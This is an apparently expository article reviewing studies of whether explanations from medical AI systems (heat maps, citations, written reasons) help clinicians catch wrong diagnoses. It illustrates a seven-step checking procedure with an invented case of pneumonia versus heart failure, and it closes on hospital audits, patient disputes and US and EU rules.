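The researchers asked six of the participants directly whether they agreed with the model. Three times, one of them certified an output after disagreeing with it, explaining that the model had got the overall diagnosis right but was too confident or not confident enough about part of the lung. Five times, participants agreed with the model's diagnosis but refused to certify it. Some of them said that the model had focused on the wrong area, or that it had done badly on a certain type of case, such as lungs with earlier surgery. Heat maps are well suited to helping physicians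 withhold trust from a correct output when the basis for it looks unsafe for later patients, but five cases can't show how well physicians do this.

The participants could also predict the model's diagnosis in about six of eight cases after seeing the explanations. This shows some understanding of the model, but not that they could tell when it was wrong, since a person can predict a wrong diagnosis and still believe it.

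### Heat maps over the bones

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a much larger test, a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. It examined whether explanations would let clinicians notice that a model was biased. Regulators had hoped they would. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

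The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to have caused the failure. They assessed two patients without a model and then six with one. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and for the other three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

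One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted the bones, whose low density reveals age, and left the lungs dark. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant these explanations to be obvious and had expected participants who saw them to stop relying on the model.

| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% that clinicians reached alone |
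|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

A clinician who saw that the heat map highlighted the bones and then ignored the model would have returned to about 73% accuracy. The heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for their effect ran from 2.7 percentage points of further harm to 7.2 points of benefit, so the trial doesn't prove that the maps were useless, but it does show that most clinicians failed to use a warning that the researchers had made as plain as they could.

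Without heat maps, the biased models led clinicians into errors, mostly diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have. Adding the heat maps did little to reduce these errors.

The trial doesn't show at what point the clinicians went wrong. Perhaps they didn't notice where the colour was, or noticed it but didn't realise it meant the model had used the bones. They may also have understood this and still let the number influence them. Jabbour suspects a lack of comprehension, saying that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Radiologists might have done better, since presumably few of the participants had much practice with such maps. But these displays are meant for hospital physicians too.

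### Citations that seem to support the answer

A language model can support its answers with citations, a form of evidence physicians know well. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with links to its sources. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

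Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. But what they thought of the citations had a strong influence on when they changed their minds:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
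| CORA wrong, physician right: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When an explanation seemed to support the AI's answer, clinicians were 43 points more likely to switch to a correct answer and 57 points more likely to give in to a wrong one. This matches the invented example, in which clinicians accept more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and become worse at telling them apart. Chanda and colleagues call this pattern a safety risk.

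The physicians were nevertheless right to pay attention to the citations. CORA was correct on 92.9% of the questions where a citation supported its answer, as judged by a majority of the physicians who rated the citations, and on 65.8% of those where none did. The table also shows 144 cases in which a physician and CORA disagreed, one of them was right, and a citation seemed supportive. CORA was right in 121 of them. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 101, fewer than if they had always switched to CORA's answer.

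The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, compared with 82.6% for physicians using it. On exam questions like these, physicians would have scored better by deferring to CORA more often. But always deferring would have meant accepting all of its mistakes, which in a clinic could matter more than average accuracy.

The study can't separate the effect of citations from the effect of seeing an answer, because nobody saw CORA's answers without sources. The direction of influence is also uncertain, because someone already persuaded by an answer may read its sources generously, even though Chanda and colleagues told the physicians to judge whether the sources supported an answer independently of whether they believed it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* more broadly criticizes studies of physicians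 assisted by language models for mostly measuring whether the diagnoses were correct and neglecting the explanations.

*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) compared how often doctors accepted diagnoses with and without written explanations. Three doctors reviewed about 500 lists of complaints, each with the diagnosis that an attending physician had recorded. In one round, they also saw an explanation by GPT-3.5, an older model, of why the complaints fitted the diagnosis. Among the roughly 475 cases that appeared in both rounds, the explanations raised the number of diagnoses accepted from 399 to 426 for one doctor, from 378 to 397 for another and from 414 to 455 for the third.

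The researchers told the model to write an argument for whatever diagnosis it received, and they estimate that 5% to 30% of its explanations contained errors. The doctors still agreed with the diagnoses more often when they saw the explanations. The extra agreement may have done no harm here, since almost all the diagnoses were presumably reasonable, but the model would also write an argument for a wrong diagnosis if given the same instructions.

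### When explanations have helped

Some studies do find a benefit. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is one, but the researchers acknowledge that they showed participants only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more likely to accept it will make them more accurate. In the invented example, if the wrong labels were left out, the explanations would raise accuracy from 80% to 90%.

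Gallée, Lisson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model*, tested explanations of both correct and wrong predictions. Six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules on CT scans were malignant. For a third of the nodules, they saw only the model's prediction. For another third, they also saw scores for features such as edge sharpness. For the rest, they saw the prediction, the scores and example images. When the model was right, the radiologists were more accurate with each addition. When it was wrong, the scores made little difference, but adding the example images made the radiologists less accurate. They also tended to be more confident in wrong predictions when they saw more explanation.

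The radiologists liked the scores because they use the same features themselves, which may be why the explanations persuaded them. However, each version of the display was tested on a different set of only 12 nodules, so the nodules may account for some of the differences between versions. The model also misclassified half of the test nodules, although its reported accuracy was 93%. At 93% accuracy, the benefit would count for much more in practice than the harm.

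The effect may also depend on experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment on skin diagnoses in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians were more resilient. Both findings would make sense if people who know less move further toward the model's answer, since they would then gain more when it is right and lose more when it is wrong.

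In other studies, adding an explanation to the label improves physicians' accuracy by almost nothing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the model's label, and 88.5% with the label and a heat map. Only the first increase was significant. The experiment is one of only eight studies, or 15.7% of the total, that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

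*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* counts results from 13 studies that measured performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in 5, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. This count is weaker evidence than a meta-analysis, which would combine the sizes of the effects. It gives a small study the same weight as a large one, and a study with no wrong advice the same weight as one where half the advice is wrong. In two studies in the review, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice, which is how explanations are supposed to work.

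Two more studies from 2026 compare kinds of explanation. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed 33 physicians and medical students eight kinds of explanation, each with one correct and one wrong diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted the wrong diagnoses. Participants most liked a box drawn around the abnormality together with a written report, but even with this display, 32% of their own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Heat maps led to the most false diagnoses.

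The study used only one wrong diagnosis for each kind of explanation, so an unusually difficult X-ray could account for that ranking. The paper also doesn't separately report how many participants trusted wrong diagnoses that came without an explanation, so the 50% can't be attributed to the explanations. One of its sample reports should have made readers suspicious, because it accompanies a diagnosis of collapsed lung tissue but describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs.

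Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung lesions with a conversational AI system. The system presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Average trust ratings ranged from 3.02 out of 5 for tables to 4.17 for highlighted text, and average time per case ranged from 88 to 106 seconds. Accuracy ranged from 95.5% to 97.3% and did not differ significantly across formats.

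The practitioners chose from only three possible diagnoses and were nearly always right, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference. All four formats also presented the same information, and nobody worked without an explanation. The study does show that a developer can change how much physicians trust a system by one point out of five just by rearranging the display. The practitioners did notice when the system made more mistakes, and their trust fell from 4.66 to 2.72.

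### Answers that are easy to check

Fok and Weld account for these mixed results by arguing that, in general, explanations improve decisions only when they make the AI's answer easier to verify, as a path drawn through a maze does. A person can then accept the answers she has verified and spend her effort on the rest.

A survey of 29 experiments checked for complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. In 5 of the experiments, the explanations let people verify the system's answer, and all 5 showed complementary performance. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow this, and 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining 3 did show it, but people did just as well when they saw only the system's answer and its confidence.

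The split is almost too clean, given that Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the studies' results were known. Only one of the 29 experiments was medical, a study of sepsis treatment, and it did not show complementary performance. Their account is still persuasive because it explains why a good explanation can fail to help. A list of the words that led a model to classify a film review as positive may be accurate, but someone still has to read the review to find out whether the reviewer liked the film.

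Most medical heat maps leave the physician with the question she started with. If a map highlights the lungs, she still has to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. Fok and Weld allow one exception, which is that a map highlighting something plainly irrelevant, such as an artefact outside the lung, can alert her to a fault in the model. The Michigan trial tested almost exactly this situation with maps that highlighted bones, and they made little difference. So showing clinicians an obvious fault may not help unless they know what to do about it. Fok and Weld partly anticipate this, noting that people often find it convenient to explain away a mismatch between the explanation and their expectations.

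Citations are easier to check, at least in part. If a system answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and quotes a trusted encyclopedia, the reader needs no further evidence. A medical citation can confirm that a drug treats a disease but not that this patient has the disease, which may be why the dermatologists found supporting citations for wrong answers. With CORA, they were more accurate than they were alone but less accurate than CORA alone, so there was no complementary performance.

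Combining text with heat maps may also have helped in Kayser's experiment by making checking easier. The text names a finding and the map shows where to look for it, so the physician can compare both with the X-ray. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined the two kinds of cue, but they didn't test this.

A variation on the maze shows why diagnoses are hard to verify. Suppose the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest. Fok and Weld predict that drawing only the path to the recommended exit wouldn't help much, because another exit might be nearer. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would help more. A diagnosis also depends on a comparison, since pneumonia has to fit the patient better than heart failure or a tumour does. If an explanation gives evidence only for pneumonia, the physician still has to assess the alternatives herself, and she may not do so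 if the case for pneumonia looks good.

### From test cases to the clinic

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, which are prepared cases that clinicians judge on a screen. No patient is at risk, and the researchers decide what the clinician can see. The radiologists in Gallée's study judged each nodule from a single flat image, without the patient's history or the full scan they normally use. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), participants viewed X-rays on their own devices, one image at a time, and were less accurate than the researchers had expected. People with less information than usual have more reason to follow a model, so such studies may exaggerate overreliance.

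Other differences work in the opposite direction and may make participants more careful than physicians are in the clinic. A participant with a bonus at stake and three minutes' rest between blocks may examine an explanation more closely than a tired physician with patients waiting. Many experiments also include a far higher share of wrong labels than a good model produces in use. A participant who sees a wrong label in every second or third case has reason to stay alert, while a physician who sees one in fifty may stop opening the heat map.

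Vignettes also require physicians to choose a diagnosis immediately. In the clinic, a physician who doubts a label can often repeat the X-ray, ask a colleague or wait a day to see how the patient does. An explanation that makes her hesitate might therefore help the patient even if it wouldn't change her answer in a survey. A physician who relies too much on a wrong label may also correct herself when the laboratory results arrive.

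Few of the experiments last long enough for physicians to learn from using the model. Kayser and colleagues point out that their experiment, a single session with 80 X-rays and no feedback on the answers, can't show how people's use of a model changes over time. After some months, a physician who finds out how her patients fared might learn that the model's written reasons sound as good when it is wrong as when it is right, and begin to discount them. Or she might get used to the model being right and stop reading the reasons.

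## How a physician can check an explanation step by step

A 74-year-old man comes to the emergency department after three days of coughing and breathlessness. He has heart failure, which means his heart pumps too weakly and fluid can build up in his lungs and legs. He ran out of his water tablets a week ago, and his legs are swollen. His temperature is 37.1°C. A chest X-ray from a portable scanner shows an enlarged heart and a hazy patch in the lower right lung.

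In this invented example, the patient's hospital has two AI systems. An image classifier labels his X-ray "pneumonia" and adds a heat map. A language model receives his record, including a written description of the X-ray, and outputs, "Pneumonia is likely. He has a cough, a temperature of 38.9°C and a dense patch in the right lower lung." His physician can check both explanations in seven steps.

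### 1. Read the case before opening the output

Before looking at the model's output, the physician reads the X-ray and the record and writes down the findings that matter. She also writes down her own estimate, say 50% for pneumonia, 40% for heart failure alone and 10% for something else. Later she can see how much the output changed her estimate and whether it left out any of her findings. If she opened the heat map first, she might never know whether she would have noticed a highlighted patch on her own.

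A physician who reads the image first can still misread it. If she and the model both mistake fluid for an infection, their agreement will make her more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports on ten months of observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large US teaching hospital. Radiologists in all three departments already worked in this order, forming their own opinion before they opened the AI tool's result. The tools had done well in published tests but gave no reasons for their results. Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly worked the results into their diagnoses. Those who diagnosed breast cancer or judged children's bone age mostly ignored the results or accepted them without much thought.

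Reading first doesn't ensure that anyone uses the output well. Because every department read first, the study can't show whether doing so made the radiologists more accurate.

Some researchers propose having the AI system go before the physician. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), a press release from a radiologists' society, describes a call by the physician Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar for a clearer division of labour. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* lists their proposed arrangements, including one in which an AI system gathers the patient's background from the record and the radiologist then interprets the image. That would save time, but a radiologist who sees only what the system selected will find it harder to notice what it left out.

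### 2. Find out what the label means and whom it fits

The label "pneumonia" can mean that the patient had a lung infection, or that a radiologist wrote the word in a report. Suppose the classifier learned from radiologists' reports, and the hospital checked its labels against such reports and found 80 of every 100 correct. Some of those 80 patients may have had heart failure that looked like pneumonia on the film. The label can therefore be correct by the developer's standard even if this man has no infection.

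The label "acute kidney injury" can mean quite different things. Pierce and colleagues count 44 definitions in use, but the review they cite, *Risk prediction models for acute kidney injury in adults* (Van Acker, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2021), found 53 in the 73 reports that gave one. The most common was a rise of at least 0.5 mg/dl or 25% in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A patient whose creatinine goes from 1.0 to 1.3 mg/dl has kidney injury by that definition, but not by one that requires a rise of 50%. The explanation "creatinine has risen by 30%" could be faithful and factually correct for a model built on either definition. To judge whether it supports the label, the physician needs to know which definition the developer used.

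Two programs can also apply the same definition differently. Pierce and colleagues give the example of low urine output "during 12 h", which can mean less than 6 ml per kilogram over the whole period or less than 0.5 ml per kilogram in every hour. For a man who weighs 80 kg, the limit is 480 ml in total on the first reading and 40 ml in each hour on the second. If he passes 400 ml, with 100 ml of it in one hour, he meets the definition of kidney injury only on the first reading.

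Many models do not use urine output. According to *Clinical prediction models for acute kidney injury*, three of the four intensive-care studies that used the international KDIGO definition left out its urine criterion. So a developer who names a recognised standard may still have changed it.

The definition can change again when someone tests the model. Van Acker and colleagues cite a review of models for kidney injury after heart procedures, in which only 5 of 19 outside validation studies used the developers' definition. The accuracy figure a physician reads may therefore be for a different label. Differing definitions probably don't fully explain the models' uneven results. *Characterization of Risk Prediction Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, which covers 150 studies, found wide variation in patients, predictors and outcomes, and could not identify any one factor as the main cause.

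The physician must also check whether the model's record covers patients like hers. If her patient has heart failure, and only 60 of 100 "pneumonia" labels are correct among such patients, she should start from 60 rather than the overall figure of 80. This step shows her when the model's answer is sound but addresses a different question, or when its accuracy was measured on different patients. She can't use it to identify which individual labels are wrong, and she can't do it at all if the hospital doesn't have the model's documentation.

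### 3. Check each stated fact

The heat map gives the physician little to check. Its colours can make a faint shadow look more definite than it is, so she switches them off and confirms that there is a patch underneath.

The written reasons include three claims about the patient. The cough and the patch are real, but the temperature is out of date. The record shows that the 38.9°C reading is from an admission in March, when he did have pneumonia.

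Even without seeing the cases, Savage's reviewers found more faults in GPT-4's explanations when its answers were wrong. A physician with the patient's record open can also catch invented and outdated facts. Nobody seems to have measured well how often models rely on outdated facts. Jiang and colleagues note that even TIMER-Eval, a test of reasoning over records from several dates, doesn't check whether a model recognises that a later entry replaces an earlier one.

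The lung radiologists in the field study worked in a similar way. Their tool drew a circle on the CT scan and gave no other information. They zoomed in on the spot, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at earlier scans. The tool marked three areas that one radiologist hadn't flagged, and he accepted two and rejected the third. Another radiologist recognised two marked spots as pieces of bone that can look like nodules.

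*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that developers should let practitioners understand how a model reaches its recommendations, so that practitioners can decide whether to change their own judgement. The lung radiologists made that decision without knowing how the tool worked, because the scan held enough other evidence for them to check the spot. Lebovitz and colleagues didn't measure whether this made the radiologists' diagnoses more accurate.

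Checking that the facts in an explanation are true doesn't show how well they support the diagnosis or whether the model used them.

### 4. Mark what is irrelevant and what is missing

Most of the heat map's colour is over the patch, but some is over the word "PORTABLE" at the edge of the film. The word may help the classifier, since sicker patients get portable scans. But the physician can already see how ill the man is, so she marks the word as irrelevant.

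The written reasons leave out the enlarged heart, the swollen legs and the missed tablets, all of which are on the list she made at the start. The image classifier could not have used the last two, because it received only the X-ray.

The physician should write down whether the explanation is relevant to the diagnosis. In the Michigan trial, most clinicians kept following a biased model even though its heat maps highlighted the bones, which were irrelevant. Writing "irrelevant" next to such a map might have helped them, but that is only a guess.

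Omissions deserve at least as much attention as irrelevant findings. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians wrote five deliberately difficult cases and 184 criteria for marking the answers. Language models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones. The models may do better on ordinary patients.

The physician will still miss anything she can't see, such as traces the scanner leaves across the whole image of the lung. She will also miss influences that the written reasons omit, such as a diagnosis in a referral letter.

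### 5. Ask what else fits the same facts

The physician now compares the explanation's conclusion with its strongest rival, using her own list of findings as well as the model's.

| Finding | Pneumonia | Heart failure alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cough and breathlessness | Fits | Fits |
| Patch in the right lung only | Fits well | Possible, but fluid usually affects both sides |
| Temperature of 37.1°C | Possible, but fever is common | Fits |
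| Enlarged heart and swollen legs | Doesn't explain them | Fits well |
| No water tablets for a week | Doesn't explain it | Fits well |

Without the false temperature, the patch is the only written reason to favour pneumonia, and it does so only mildly. The heat map can't help her choose between the diagnoses, because the patch is in the same place under either one.

This comparison guards against settling on one diagnosis too early, which language models tend to do. Jiang and colleagues also describe a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at listing possibilities early on, often settling on one disease while others were still plausible.

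The table won't help her catch a diagnosis that isn't in it, such as a blood clot in the lung. The man may also have both diseases, in which case showing that one fits does little to rule out the other.

### 6. Change the decisive finding and run it again

She can edit the language model's input. She makes a copy to keep the real record intact and replaces the old temperature with 37.1°C. She runs the model ten times on each version. It answers "pneumonia" all ten times with the original text, but only three times with the corrected text. The false temperature evidently had a large effect.

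If the answer had stayed the same, she would have learned much less, since another finding might have been enough to produce it. She also needs to repeat the test because the answer can vary between runs. A fall from ten runs with the same answer to eight could easily be chance, so ten runs will reveal only large effects.

The X-ray viewer doesn't let the physician cover the patch or the word "PORTABLE", so she can't test the heat map on this patient.

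Of the seven steps, this step has the strongest evidence that it can expose what influenced a model. Researchers have changed models' answers by planting hints in medical questions and by swapping the markers on X-rays. But the researchers chose what to change and had time for hundreds of runs. A physician has to guess which finding mattered, and the explanation may not name it.

### 7. Decide how far to rely on the output

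The faults in the written reasons remove the support that the answer seemed to provide, so the physician goes back to her own estimate. The faults don't show that the man is free of pneumonia. She also shouldn't read three answers out of ten as a 30% probability, because repeating the question measures how consistent the model is, not how often it is right.

The heat map did better, but it adds almost nothing. It shows that the classifier probably responded to something in an area where she had already seen a patch, and the label means only that a radiologist would probably suspect pneumonia. So her estimate stays at about 50%.

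At 50% she may well start antibiotics, which are fairly safe. She also treats the heart failure, which neither system mentioned, and orders a blood test for natriuretic peptide, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. She caught the heart failure in large part because of the first step, when she listed it before opening anything. The later steps kept her from dropping it after seeing two confident answers.

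Some clinicians already limit their reliance in a similar way. For *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who were trying a model on made-up patient records. The psychologists first made sense of the output, then considered what could go wrong, and then decided when they would rely on it. They accepted the model for low-risk tasks, such as screening patients before an interview. They valued seeing its uncertainty and the findings that counted for and against each prediction. The study recorded how trust formed but can't show whether the psychologists trusted the right predictions.

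### Finding the time

The breast radiologists in the field study typically assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The tool often marked tissue they had already judged normal, and after years of this they dismissed most marks at a glance. One said evaluating the results was not worth her time. The lung radiologists were busy too, but they believed the tool found nodules they would have missed. Physicians will probably keep following a checking routine only if they think it has helped them before.

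A physician can also save time by skipping the later steps when nothing in the output could change the treatment.

### What only a hospital can find out

One physician sees too few wrong labels to learn from her own patients how much a failed check should lower her confidence. Suppose she checks 250 explanations in a year, 50 of them for wrong labels, and 30 of those 50 pass. The true pass rate for wrong labels could be anywhere from about 46% to 73%. A hospital that pooled 2,000 cases, with 400 wrong labels, could narrow the range to about 55% to 65%.

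She would also need to know the true diagnosis every time. The radiologists in the field study often didn't get full feedback on what happened to their patients, so it remained unclear whether ignoring the tool had been a mistake.

A hospital audit could work like this:

- Staff draw cases at random and include those where the physician and the model agreed.
- Specialists who haven't seen the output establish the true diagnosis. If they took it from a record that the model had influenced, the model would look more accurate than it is.
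- Physicians who don't know which labels are right pass or fail each explanation. Two of them review some of the same cases, to show how far they agree.
- An analyst compares passes and failures among labels with similar confidence scores, to see whether the explanations add anything to the score.

The hospital can then tell its physicians, for example, that when an explanation fails the check, the chance that the label is correct falls from 80% to 60%.

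Testing the heat map is a job for engineers. They can cover the word "PORTABLE" on several hundred X-rays, or swap it between X-rays, and measure how the classifier's output changes. They should repeat the tests when the hospital buys a new scanner or the developer updates the software.

### When the patient disputes the diagnosis

Suppose the man asks why he is getting antibiotics when the trouble last time was his heart. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) think that what a clinician needs in order to answer depends on why the patient is asking. (This is Søren Holm, not the Holm who named the Validation View.)

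If a patient wants to know how certain the diagnosis is, the physician has to tell him how accurate the AI system is and why she did or didn't follow it. If the diagnosis surprises him, she also has to explain why the evidence doesn't favour the one he expected. If he suspects something went wrong, he may want to know who developed the system, whether anyone tested it for bias and how the staff use it. A patient who believes a wrong diagnosis could harm him needs an effective way to contest it, and Ploug and Holm think this may include a right to a second opinion.

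They argue that the usual explanation tools supply only part of this. A heat map or a list of SHAP scores does concern a single output, so their claim that such tools describe a system in general, and not why it gave one patient a particular label, is too sweeping. They are more convincing when they say that the tools often don't show why a system rejected the alternatives. The physician can answer that question from her comparison of pneumonia with heart failure. She needs much the same information when she herself disputes the output: how accurate the system is for such patients, what data it received, and which evidence favours the rival diagnosis.

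### What the law expects

US and EU rules both call for output that a professional can judge for herself. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that the developer intends the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), is not binding. It recommends that developers describe the inputs, method, data and validation results in plain language, and that the output point out missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions doesn't meet the criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that analyses medical images fails a different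 criterion, as Faruq and Deoras (2026) of the FDA explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The X-ray classifier therefore remains a regulated device however well a physician can review its output. A language model that listed possible diagnoses from the record could qualify for the exemption. In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include most medical AI, to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a 2026 amendment means this duty applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned for those devices.

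### Testing the whole procedure

No trial has tested this sequence of steps. The CORA study came close to testing two of them: dermatology physicians first answered alone, then judged the system's citations. They usually gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. Comparing CORA's answer with the strongest alternative might have prevented some of those mistakes, though we can't tell from the study.

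A fair trial would need three groups of physicians working on the same cases. The first would see the labels and explanations. The second would see both and also follow the seven steps. The third would see only the labels but spend as much extra time rereading the case as the second group spends on the steps. Without the third group, researchers couldn't tell whether checking the explanation had helped or whether the physicians had benefited from spending more time on the case.
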